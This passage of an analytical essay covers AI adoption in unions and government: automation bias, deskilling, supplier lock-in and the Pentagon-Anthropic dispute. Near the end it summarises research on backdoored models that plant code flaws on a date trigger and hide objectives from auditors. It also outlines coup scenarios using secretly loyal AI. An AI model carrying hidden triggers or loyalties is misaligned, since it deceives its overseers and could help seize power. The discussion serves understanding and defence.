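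The AFT has criticised the industry despite the funding. In May 2026 it called for a ban on AI tools for elementary school pupils and a tax on large technology companies (Sparks 2026, *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans*). Weingarten said the companies had kept their promise not to influence the curriculum but had been slow to accept the academy's safety and privacy standards, which would require changes to their products. The union also asked the federal government to develop teacher training independent of AI developers.

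Microsoft signed a binding version of the standards in September, and AFT announced an agreement with Anthropic in November. Among other things, Microsoft may not train AI models on student or teacher data, apart from some safety-related data, and must report breaches within 72 hours. *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) reports that the company may still use usage data to improve its products once it has removed identifying details, although AI can sometimes work out who such data describes. Under the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), school districts must request the same protections if they want them in their own contracts.

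The AFT had leverage without a strike because the companies wanted access to schools and the endorsement of a union with nearly 1.9 million members. The union used that leverage to get commitments on privacy and safety, which help a company sell its products to schools. It would probably have a harder time getting a promise that schools will not use those products to replace teachers. A teacher at a training session in San Antonio asked whether AI would replace teachers, and the main terms that Sparks lists for Microsoft's agreement do not address the question.

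The academy could also influence teachers even if no company interferes in its courses. Teachers at the San Antonio session made lesson plans with ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, and one said afterwards that she could not imagine going back. Including several companies' tools avoids favouring one supplier, but it still makes teachers more likely to use AI. A better test of the union's independence would be whether the academy also teaches them when to refuse a tool and how to negotiate over one.

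### A faster office or more say for members

*The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) reports that some union leaders who embrace AI face resistance from their own members. The Communications Workers of America drew up its bargaining principles through a committee of members, including people who had worked with AI in call centres and journalism (NABET-CWA, *CWA Shapes the Future of AI at Work with New Principles*). This is slower than having head office ask a model for a policy, but the members know how the software affects their work.

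The drivers' projects benefited from the same kind of knowledge. The Colorado union suggested measuring the platform's share of fares. In Britain, drivers who met the researchers helped choose what to measure. One driver complained that Uber counted as work only the time between accepting a job and dropping off the passenger. If the study had left out waiting time, it would have missed most of the fall in hourly pay.

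A member who has just lost a job needs speed more than a vote on the union's AI policy, which would help them little, because a steward must find the right clause before the deadline. Dillon expects the time saved searching documents to be spent investigating cases and talking with members. If the union instead cuts its staff, or members take every question to a chatbot, stewards will have fewer of the conversations in which they learn what members are angry about and whether they would strike.

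LRI Online reports that unions also use AI to forecast how likely a strike is. A forecast might help leaders decide when to call a strike vote, but it can't replace the vote, because members have to be willing to lose their pay. They are more likely to accept that risk for demands they helped write.

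## How assistance turns into delegation

Few institutions would knowingly hand their judgement to a machine. They are more likely to do it through small changes that each look reasonable at the time. A union whose members take their questions to a chatbot still has stewards, and an agency whose drafts come from a model still has lawyers, but these people may decide much less than their titles suggest.

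### How an office comes to depend on a tool

In a hypothetical example, twelve officers hear appeals from people the government has refused disability benefits. Each officer reads the files, weighs the evidence and writes ten decisions a week. The office then buys a language model that reads each file and drafts a decision.

At first the officers read every file and form a view before they look at the draft. The drafts are good, so each officer finishes 15 decisions a week. The backlog shrinks, and the head of the office raises the target to 20. To meet it, officers begin with the draft and open the file only if something looks wrong. Nobody has told them to be less careful, but the office now issues more decisions than they can properly review.

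Then experienced officers leave. If a tenth of the officers leave each year and the office replaces them, after five years about 41% of the staff (1 − 0.9^5) will never have decided an appeal there without the tool, and after ten years about 65%. The office might instead save money by not replacing them, since the remaining officers can keep up. If the model is then unavailable for a week, the office will decide almost no appeals.

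People and employers who expect AI to take over a task have less reason to spend years learning or teaching it, so training may decline even before the tool works well. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment."

An agency can also come to depend on AI for work its staff have never done. Medicaid and SNAP, which provide health insurance and food aid to low-income Americans, will check people's eligibility more often from 2027. States are giving some of this time-consuming work to AI instead of government workers, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026).

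Each step could have gone differently. The head of the appeals office could have kept the target at ten and asked officers to spend the spare time on hard cases. Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to tell AI that strengthens people from AI that displaces them. For a single office, a rough test is whether the staff can explain the tool's output, whether they ever reject it, and whether they could do the work without it.

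### Rejecting bad advice

An official with automation bias will approve wrong drafts along with right ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably. The appeals office has the same problem, because an officer can approve a draft with one click but has to rewrite a page to change it.

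Such experiments may exaggerate the danger for officials. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks they had no stake in and knew little about, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the evidence for automation bias was much weaker or absent.

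One of the few experiments with officials had a similar result. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) found no automation bias among 1,345 Dutch civil servants, or in two earlier experiments with citizens. But the civil servants may have been unusually wary, because they took part shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to police childcare benefits.

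Training may help too. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. They compared the cadets with 702 young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task. After a first guess, participants usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. On the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. The estimates are 8% and 18% when counting only the rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

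The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that their adviser had been extensively tested as when they were told it was still in training, while the public made almost no distinction. Military training may not explain this difference, since the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people knew more about AI. The cadets were less gullible but no better at using good advice. Both groups failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, though some of these people may have been confident in their first answer.

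The closest evidence to the work of a benefits office comes from Los Angeles. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers a test of 45 difficult questions about SNAP. The caseworkers worked for non-profit organisations that help people apply and did not decide applications themselves. Those without a chatbot got 49% right. The others saw a chatbot suggestion with each question, and the researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53% to 100%.

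Even the worst chatbots raised the caseworkers' average score by 8 percentage points, and the best raised it by 27. But on easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer alone, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. On hard questions, caseworkers with a perfect chatbot still got only 65% right, because they rejected many correct suggestions. Caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. Their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04).

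These caseworkers rejected many suggestions, but not because they could tell which ones were wrong. They would still pass a test of only whether staff ever reject the output. A trial in Colorado shows almost the opposite pattern. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) built a tool that drafts follow-up questions for unemployment claimants and their former employers. Eight state adjudicators prepared 788 sets of questions for past claims, using the tool in some weeks and not in others.

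The adjudicators discarded only 1% of the tool's drafts, but they used only 22% unedited. Senior staff who did not know who had written each version strongly preferred the edited versions to the raw drafts. A low discard rate is therefore not enough to show rubber-stamping, and an office should check whether its staff's changes improve the output as well as how many drafts they discard.

The adjudicators in the Colorado trial had no backlog to clear, so their conditions were easier than in most benefits offices. Reviewers preferred the questions they wrote without AI to those the agency had originally sent in the same cases, by 56% to 26%. People who have time to think may do well with or without a tool. All eight adjudicators called the AI tool useful, but it did not improve average quality, and it saved an average of four seconds per draft, a difference that could easily be due to chance.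 Their managers could have raised targets based on those opinions alone.

Better models will make fewer mistakes, but people may catch a smaller share of them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If the model in the appeals office gets one decision in 200 wrong, an officer who handles 20 a week will see a mistake about once every ten weeks, and it is hard to stay alert for something so rare. The total number of errors could still fall, so the claimants might be better off even as the officers' checks became less effective.

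Many governments rely on such checks by law or policy. In 2022 Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee governments' algorithms, and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. The policies may do harm, because they make a faulty tool look safe and let the agency and its supplier blame the person who was supposed to catch the error. The Transportation Department's vague requirement that an employee validate AI results has this weakness.

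The Colorado trial counts against the broadest version of Green's first claim, because the adjudicators improved the drafts. It does not refute his second claim. Naming a human reviewer in a policy does not show that the review works, and the appeals office could comply with most such policies even if its officers barely opened the files.

### Explaining the output

An officer who has hardly read a file can still give reasons for the decision, because the draft supplies them. Ascher quotes Bridget Dooling, a former White House regulatory official, on this risk: "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking."

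A draft may also change what its reader believes. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. These participants' posts leaned towards the assistant's side, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

The participants were members of the public, and many had no firm view on the question they wrote about. An officer with ten years of experience may be harder to sway about who counts as disabled. The researchers also deliberately biased the assistant, whereas an ordinary model's slant may be weaker and harder to identify. But an officer who handles 20 appeals a week reads about 1,000 drafts a year, and one short writing task cannot show how that affects their judgement.

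Marsh (2026), in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, asks what it would mean for democracy if officials let AI shape their decisions. Even a small effect could matter because so many officials may use the same model. Human drafters have biases too, but one may be too strict about missing paperwork and another too lenient. Their colleagues can see the difference and argue about it. If one model nudges every officer towards strictness, the whole office becomes stricter and no officer looks unusually strict to the others.

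A manager who wants to know whether officers understand their decisions should close the tool and ask which fact in the file would have changed the result if it were different. Asking for the reasons reveals less, because officers can repeat them from the draft. An officer who had weighed the evidence could say that the claim would have succeeded if the doctor's letter had covered the winter, but one who had only read the draft would probably have to look it up.

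### Working without the tool

Deskilling is the loss of an ability that people stop practicing because a machine does the work. Some of this loss is harmless, such as no longer being good at cutting up photocopied comments with scissors. The abilities that matter most are the ones staff need to check the tool or to do its work when it fails.

Some of the best evidence comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced the tool, and 22.4% afterwards. The study did not assign doctors at random, so a heavier workload or a change in patients might explain part of the drop. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a different skill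 from weighing a claimant's evidence, and may fade at a different rate.

New recruits may never acquire the skill in the first place. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did much better on practice problems than students without one, but scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. Officials learning a job differ from teenagers practising for an exam, but the appeals office trains its new officers in much the same way if they start by correcting finished drafts.

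Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement of what officials can still do after years of using AI. Research on office workers relies mostly on self-reports. In a 2025 survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, for example, people reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI. Less effort may weaken their skills, or it may just mean that the tool has removed some drudgery.

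Using an AI tool does not always lead to dependence, either. A chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles improved their accuracy in a randomised trial, but they tended to use it less over a 14-week pilot, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*. In Colorado, the two adjudicators who said the tool often suggested topics they might have missed wrote weaker questions than their colleagues when they worked without it, but equally good ones when they used it. They may be learning from the tool what to ask, or relying on it in place of a skill they will now never develop. To find out, the agency would have to take the tool away again and compare their work with what they wrote before the trial.

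### Why the drift might not stop

Several writers argue that even an institution that notices it is losing skills will usually have reasons not to slow down, hire people and train them. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) imagines governments in about 2049, after AI has become able to do most mental work. "Policy myopia" is the habit of attending to visible crises and neglecting slow, structural dangers. In this scenario, AI can respond to each crisis immediately, so human deliberation looks like a bottleneck and institutions rationally remove it. Each time they bypass people, those people lose some of the expertise and standing they would need to object the next time. Voters keep their votes and officials keep their formal powers, but neither can effectively challenge what the AI systems do.

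In Sahoo's simulation, people's capacity to contest decisions falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Safeguards such as registers for challenging decisions only delay this to between 25 and 35 years, because using them takes expertise that is also shrinking. These figures come from a model of an imagined future and are not a forecast for any actual government. The reasoning behind them is more useful because it explains why a conscientious manager would raise the target in the appeals office, and why a right to complain might not help claimants if nobody in the office could still judge a complaint.

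Sahoo's remedy is to keep some decisions slow on purpose, because the ability to deliberate weakens without use. The argument is less convincing where it treats human judgement only as a burden. Officials who can explain a decision also help an agency win in court and keep the public's cooperation, so an agency that uses too little human judgement may later lose both cases and cooperation. That depends on judges and voters still being able to tell good reasons from bad ones.

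Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one part of society can rescue another in this way. They warn against shifting burdens, for example by relying on the state to replace lost wages. Asking the state to shield people from harmful AI-made culture would also shift a burden, and it would give the state more power over what its citizens see and say at a time when it needed them less.

Giving public institutions AI could shift the burden in the same way. If a benefits agency uses an algorithm to refuse claims, claimants need quick appeals, and the appeals office uses another algorithm to provide them. This protects claimants better from the agency, but only as long as the appeals office still answers to people. If an oversight board then uses AI to check the appeals office, the protection also depends on the board's model.

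AI could add to the problem by making the law too complex for people to follow unaided, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Few people can already follow tax law without an accountant, but accountants and tax inspectors can still read it and explain it to a legislator who wants to change it. If officials also needed AI to work out what their own rules required, the appeals office could check a draft only against another model's reading of the law.

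In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), Hartzog and Silbey, law professors at Boston University, make the most sweeping case, arguing that AI erodes expertise, cuts decision-making short and isolates people from one another. They call AI "a death sentence for civic institutions", and by institutions they mean the shared norms and roles that make courts, universities or the press work, not just the organisations themselves.

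They argue that relying on AI for expertise causes problems even when the AI is right, because staff become less skilled and less valued, and stop passing on what they know to their successors. When it is wrong, somebody has to spend time repairing the damage. Part of this argument rests on the claim that AI can only draw on knowledge people have already fed it. Newer models have made that claim hard to defend.

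Their point about decisions applies even when AI does its job well. When an insurer uses AI to choose which medical bills to pay, a patient may learn only that their costs have gone up, because the rule behind the refusal is hidden in the software. The people who would have applied that rule also lose the chance to question it. In the appeals office, two officers might once have argued over how to treat a claimant who could work on some days but not others, and led the office to change its guidance. If both start from the same AI draft, they may never find out that they disagree.

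### Fallible subordinates and real alternatives

A common reply is that officials have always signed other people's work. Ministers rely on civil servants and judges on clerks, and these subordinates make mistakes, flatter their superiors and sometimes mislead them. Ascher concludes that relying on AI carries familiar risks, which agencies can manage with clear instructions and attentive supervision.

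This is right about individual errors. A senior officer who reads a trainee's draft carelessly is in no better position than one who reads a model's draft carelessly. But a trainee learns by writing drafts, and in ten years may be checking other people's. A developer may improve a model too, but that doesn't give the office a future supervisor. The trainee can also refuse to write an unjust decision, or tell a journalist about it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will remove this kind of check on the state.

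Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, wrote a reply to Hartzog and Silbey. Perlman thinks they compare AI with institutions as they are supposed to work, not as they do, according to Paul Horwitz's (2026) review of both papers in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. For someone who cannot afford a lawyer, the alternative to imperfect AI help is often no help at all. Perlman thought of nearly all the points in the reply but had Anthropic's model Claude help draft the text. Many readers would count this as assistance, since Perlman could presumably defend each point without Claude.

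The record of benefits offices gives reason to ask Perlman's question. Magesh and colleagues cite estimates that 44% of food stamp refusals are wrong, and note that the share of unemployment payments made on time fell from 90% to 52% during the pandemic. A claimant who waits months for a mistaken refusal gains little from a human having written it. But replacing people can be worse. A system that Michigan introduced in 2013 to detect fraudulent unemployment claims falsely accused more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines as high as $100,000.

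Horwitz sees the dispute as one about how to handle risk. Perlman weighs the harms and benefits of each use, while Hartzog and Silbey can be read as treating the loss of institutions as catastrophic and irreversible enough to call for precaution. The three questions suit Perlman's approach better, because an office can apply them to one tool at a time. They would not reveal a loss that builds up across many offices when each office passes on its own.

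The remaining reply is that an institution that refuses AI loses influence anyway. Kulveit and colleagues themselves predict that those who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually lose out to those who do not. They also warn that a country that gave up the economic benefits of AI to protect its citizens' influence might end up in a world run by countries that had not.

The pressure is weaker for a regulator than for a company or an army. A regulator can't lose customers to a rival, and it keeps its legal powers even when it is slow. But it can still lose influence. If a bank changes its products every week and its supervisor needs a year to examine one, the supervisor's staff may understand everything they write but have almost no effect on what the bank does.

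### Influence and control

Both sides describe a real loss, and a simple formula can show how the losses compare:

human influence = the institution's influence on events × people's control of the institution

Each factor runs from 0 to 1. An influence of 1 would mean that the institution determined everything in its field, and a control of 1 would mean that people decided everything the institution did. The table uses invented numbers to apply the formula to a regulator with three possible policies.

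| Policy | Influence on events | People's control | Human influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adoption | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Heavy delegation | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Checked use | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 |

With these numbers, the regulator that delegates heavily has three times as much influence on events as the one that refuses AI, but people have less influence through it. Checked use gives people the most influence because it doubles the regulator's influence on events and only moderately reduces their control over the regulator. Heavy delegation would beat refusal if people's control stayed above 0.3, and would beat checked use if it stayed above about 0.47.

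The order of these options can also change over time. Suppose checked use slowly turns into delegation, as it did in the appeals office, and people's control falls by 0.05 a year. After five years, control is down to 0.45 and human influence is 0.18, the same as if the regulator had refused AI. But human influence may also fall under refusal. If the supervised companies keep getting faster and the regulator's influence on events halves to 0.1, human influence drops to 0.09, which is less than under heavy delegation.

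The formula leaves out what an institution does with the influence that people don't control. A weather service that ran mostly on AI might use that influence harmlessly, but a police force might use it against the public. People would then be better off with a weaker force, even if the product of the two numbers were the same. The formula also treats "people" as one group, although a minister may gain control of an office while claimants and junior officials lose it.

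Nobody has measured either factor for any institution, or the rate at which checked use turns into delegation. Measuring them is difficult partly because, according to Kulveit and colleagues, there is often no outside standard to measure against. Experiments on automation bias measure only a small part of control, which is whether a person catches a particular error on a particular day. They provide little evidence about whether anyone in the office could still change how the office works.

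An office could detect a decline without the absolute numbers by repeating the Colorado comparison every year. Reviewers who do not know which version is which would judge whether the staff's edits still improved the drafts. If the edits stopped making a difference, the model might have become so good that little was left to improve, or the officers might have stopped thinking. To find out which, the office could have the same officers decide a few appeals without the tool.

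## Dependence on the companies that supply the AI

Supplier dependence means an institution can no longer do without an outside company's AI. An office that can still decide cases without its AI tool can turn down a bad contract for it. Dependence is most awkward for public bodies that are supposed to supervise the supplier.

Suppose a state attorney general suspects that OpenAI has hidden safety incidents, and the company hands over two million pages of technical logs. The staff can't read them all, and the only AI tool they are allowed to use runs on ChatGPT. If they use it, OpenAI's own product will determine which pages they see. Their questions, which reveal what they suspect, may also pass through the company's servers. Without the tool, the investigation could take years.

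Vaintrob warned in April 2025 that AI companies could use their position as suppliers to evade oversight, steer policy and, in extreme cases, subvert democracy. An agency is most exposed if it has no experienced staff, cannot compare rival products and cannot afford to build its own. Vaintrob thinks Microsoft, which sells around 85% of the US government's office software, may already have this kind of leverage.

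A company that supplies AI to an agency can raise its price, withdraw its service, learn from official data, or provide a model that favours the company's own views. It gains more power if the agency loses the staff who could judge the product. Governments and suppliers have already had open conflicts over price and withdrawal, but there is much less evidence about misused data and slanted models.

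### Almost free for the first year

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of US federal agencies, began signing deals in which AI companies charged almost nothing for their tools. The deals were due to expire in 2026, and by then many officials were used to the tools. Will (2026), in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, reports that, according to OpenAI, more than a million government employees have access to ChatGPT.

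| Supplier | Introductory price | Later terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | Half the normal price, charged by use, until the end of 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 per user | 40% off the normal price, charged by use |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | Same price, extended twice, now until 28 February 2027 |

Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reports that federal agencies were struggling with "dependency on promotional pricing" when Anthropic introduced its new terms. Charging by use also makes costs hard to predict, because a few heavy users can account for much of the bill. With a 40% discount, an agency that quadruples its use pays 2.4 times the full price of its original use.

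GSA estimates the savings from the AI deals at $1.4 billion, or $400 for each of about 3.5 million federal employees (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). Agencies would probably have bought far less at full price, so the real saving is smaller. But the figure gives some idea of how much the companies were willing to forgo to get their products into government.

After cyberattacks on the US government in the early 2020s, the Biden administration asked technology companies for help and received some "free" upgrades. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) draws on ProPublica's reporting about those upgrades to warn that cheap AI will have a price too.

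So far, agencies have paid moderate prices. OpenAI and Anthropic still give large discounts, and Google has kept its old price. OpenAI and Anthropic also require no minimum purchase, so an agency can use less of their AI or switch to another supplier. No public evidence shows that a discount led to gentler regulation of any of these companies.

An agency's bargaining position depends on how much it would cost to switch suppliers. For example, an agency might pay its supplier $2 million a year while a rival offers an equally good service at the same price. If switching cost $3 million in testing, training and rebuilt connections, the supplier could charge almost $3 million a year over a three-year contract before switching became cheaper. If the agency had already tested and connected the rival's model, switching might cost only $300,000, and the limit would fall to $2.1 million a year. The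 agency could therefore spend almost $900,000 a year on keeping the rival ready and still save money, provided the supplier would otherwise have charged as much as it could.

### The Pentagon leaves Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over how the military could use the company's AI model, Claude. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

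In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. When it refused, President Trump told agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth said soldiers would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud*, 2026). The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk under powers the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026).

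On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days, by 2 September. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that it had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models by 10 September. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026), published on 20 October, describes the withdrawal as coming more than a month after the deadline. So one of the richest buyers in the world, with several rival suppliers eager to take over, needed more than six months to stop using Claude.

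Michael said in an interview that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading model changes so often (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The same article shows how dependence also grows through staff's everyday work. One official will not look at staff work that hasn't been through AI at least once. The official wants people to learn the tools, but a team that works under this rule for years may find it hard to stop using AI.

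The courts have disagreed about the designations. In August a federal judge in California struck one down as unlawful retaliation and noted that the Pentagon had kept trying to work with the company it called a danger, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other, which rests on a different law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a security risk in its systems. Seventeen former officials from both parties have asked the court to reconsider and warned that the ruling threatens all defence contractors, according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026).

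Anthropic and the Pentagon could each end their relationship, but ending it hurt both. Anthropic lost military business and received a damaging label, but it kept other government customers. The General Services Administration signed its expanded agreement for Claude in the same month that the Pentagon withdrew.

It is hard to say which outcome would have left people with more influence. Kulveit and colleagues value officials who can refuse an order, and Anthropic's refusal was a similar check on the state. But voters did not choose Anthropic, and a company that can forbid surveillance could also forbid the use of its model in an investigation of its own business. Yet if the government can punish any supplier that refuses, the military's AI will do whatever military leaders consider lawful.

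In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military intelligence unit, after the Guardian reported that the unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Earlier that year the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to a Microsoft email account following US sanctions, according to the Associated Press. Microsoft denies that it suspended services to the court, which later chose to replace its Microsoft office software with an open-source product. Foreign institutions therefore have to consider what both the supplier and its government might do.

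### Official data and slanted models

Nobody has publicly shown that an AI company used a regulator's queries to defend itself against that regulator. GSA's agreement with OpenAI includes protection for government data, and an agency can forbid a supplier from training on what its staff type. But the supplier could still learn from patterns of use. If a competition authority's use of a model tripled in the week after the supplier announced a merger, the supplier could guess why from its billing data, without reading any queries.

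At least one AI model is publicly known to have favoured its owner's views. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, searched for Musk's own posts before answering some controversial questions. xAI then changed the model's instructions. Users could spot this because Grok displayed its searches, but a preference learned in training would be harder to see. The Pentagon has since added Grok to its AI portal alongside Gemini and ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). No study has measured whether a supplier's slant changed an official decision, although the writing-assistant experiment by Jakesch and colleagues suggests that it could.

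The buyer can also push a model's answers in its own direction. Under an order Trump signed in July 2025, agencies may buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles", and someone in the executive branch has to decide what counts as unbiased. Microsoft, Palantir and Nvidia have objected to parts of GSA's draft contract terms, including these principles, according to Will (2026), *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

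Developers can also hide a behaviour so that ordinary testing misses it. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed this in 2024 by training models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. In 2025 Marks and colleagues, also mostly at Anthropic, trained a hidden objective into a model and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which like most government buyers could only use the model as a customer would, failed.

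### AI and the seizure of power

Such control over a model could help someone seize power, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025). Anyone attempting this has always needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse, but sufficiently capable AI could do their work instead.

A head of government might replace soldiers and ministry staff with AI systems that obey only the leader. The head of an AI company might build models with a secret loyalty, sell them to the state, and wait until enough of the state depended on them. Or a few senior people in a company or a government might keep the most capable models to themselves and use their advantage in planning, hacking and persuasion until nobody could stop them.

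As far as is publicly known, no one has attempted any of this. The experiments show that a developer can plant a hidden behaviour in a model, but they come nowhere near showing that armed forces would follow it. A secret loyalty would also have to survive updates and testing, and every engineer who knew about it would have to go along with it. That last protection weakens as AI does more of the work of building AI, because fewer people would need to know.

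A ministry that replaces 10,000 officials with one model works faster, but whoever controls the model controls the work those officials used to do. Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to train their models to refuse to help with a coup, and to let outsiders audit the models for secret loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

### Ways to keep the option to leave

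The main remedies protect against different dangers.

| Remedy | Can a company cut off the service? | Can a company see the agency's queries? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several commercial suppliers | Only part of it | Possibly, and more than one company may | Testing and connecting each model |
| In-house experts | Yes, but the agency can prepare | Possibly | Salaries that compete with the industry's |
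| A publicly built model | No | No, on public computers | Computing power, and probably a weaker model |
| A model with downloadable weights | Not the version already downloaded | No, on the agency's own computers | Running it, and being months behind |

Using several suppliers would solve much of the attorney general's problem, because the staff could use Google's model to examine OpenAI's logs. It would not help where the companies share an interest. For example, a legislature drafting a tax on AI companies could choose among a dozen models, but every developer would prefer a lower tax.

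An agency with several suppliers also needs staff who can compare their products. Tech Force, a federal programme to recruit engineers, had hired 500 by November 2026, about half its initial goal, according to FedScoop. Outside experts are not always a good substitute. Dudley notes that cloud companies pay the supposedly independent assessors who check the security of their services for the government, and that DOGE targeted the small federal office responsible for cloud security early on. Vaintrob suggests separating decisions about buying AI from decisions about regulating it, so that an official who needs a discount from a company is not also judging its conduct.

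In September 2025, two Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a public model, with its weights and documentation of its training data. Outsiders can examine how it was made, but it was much less capable than the best commercial models. Public ownership also still leaves someone with the power to shape the model. If a president's office ran the model that everyone in government used, that would make the first of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios easier to carry out.

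An agency can end its dependence on a supplier more quickly by using a model with downloadable weights, which it can run on its own machines and keep even if the developer goes bankrupt or changes its terms. But the best such model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in December 2026, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Sebastian Raschka calculated both figures from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

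If that lag carried over to METR's time horizons, which double about every 3.6 months, the Chinese model could handle tasks a little over half as long as the leading models can, and the American one about a third as long. That gap would matter to a regulator examining a company that uses the newest models. For everyday work, the government's own restrictions can hold officials back more than using a model six months behind would. One defence official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems, which did not let the official build AI agents or connect the model to an inbox.

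The Chinese model's smaller lag carries a different risk. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees called American companies' growing use of Chinese models a security risk that would take years to undo. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. A model on an isolated government computer can't send data to China, but it may still give slanted answers or contain planted flaws. In 2025 a US government evaluation found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. Auditors with the weights have a better chance of finding such problems than customers of a closed model, though the experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests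 they would also want the training data, which developers rarely publish.

A US agency that avoids Chinese models must choose between the newest closed models and open American ones that are about six months older. The open models may become harder to buy. Will reports that suppliers also object that GSA's draft terms might exclude open-source AI. An agency that relies on Amazon's free weights would still depend on Amazon to release the next version. If Amazon did not, the agency could keep using the old version but would fall further behind each month.

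### When the executive has the better AI

These remedies concern a government's relationship with companies, but AI can also shift power within a government. Vaintrob warns that if most government bodies have little AI expertise, the few that use AI well may take on more responsibility than the others, even if nobody intends it. In the United States, the executive branch has the government's purchasing agency, the largest budgets and most of the technical staff.

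Price is not the main obstacle to adopting AI in the other branches. Anthropic's $1 offer in August 2025 included Congress and the courts. The following month, the House of Representatives announced a trial of Microsoft's Copilot for up to 6,000 staff. Courts have been slower, and fewer than a quarter of the federal judges in the survey described earlier used AI every week.

Suppose a department uses AI to produce 40 proposed rules a month, and a congressional committee has the staff to examine five. With the same model, the committee might examine 15 and choose better which ones to examine. But the department also has the inspection reports, the complaints and the records of how it used the model. Without these, the committee can only check whether the published reasoning is consistent. Because both use the same model, the committee's analysis would also tend to repeat the department's errors.

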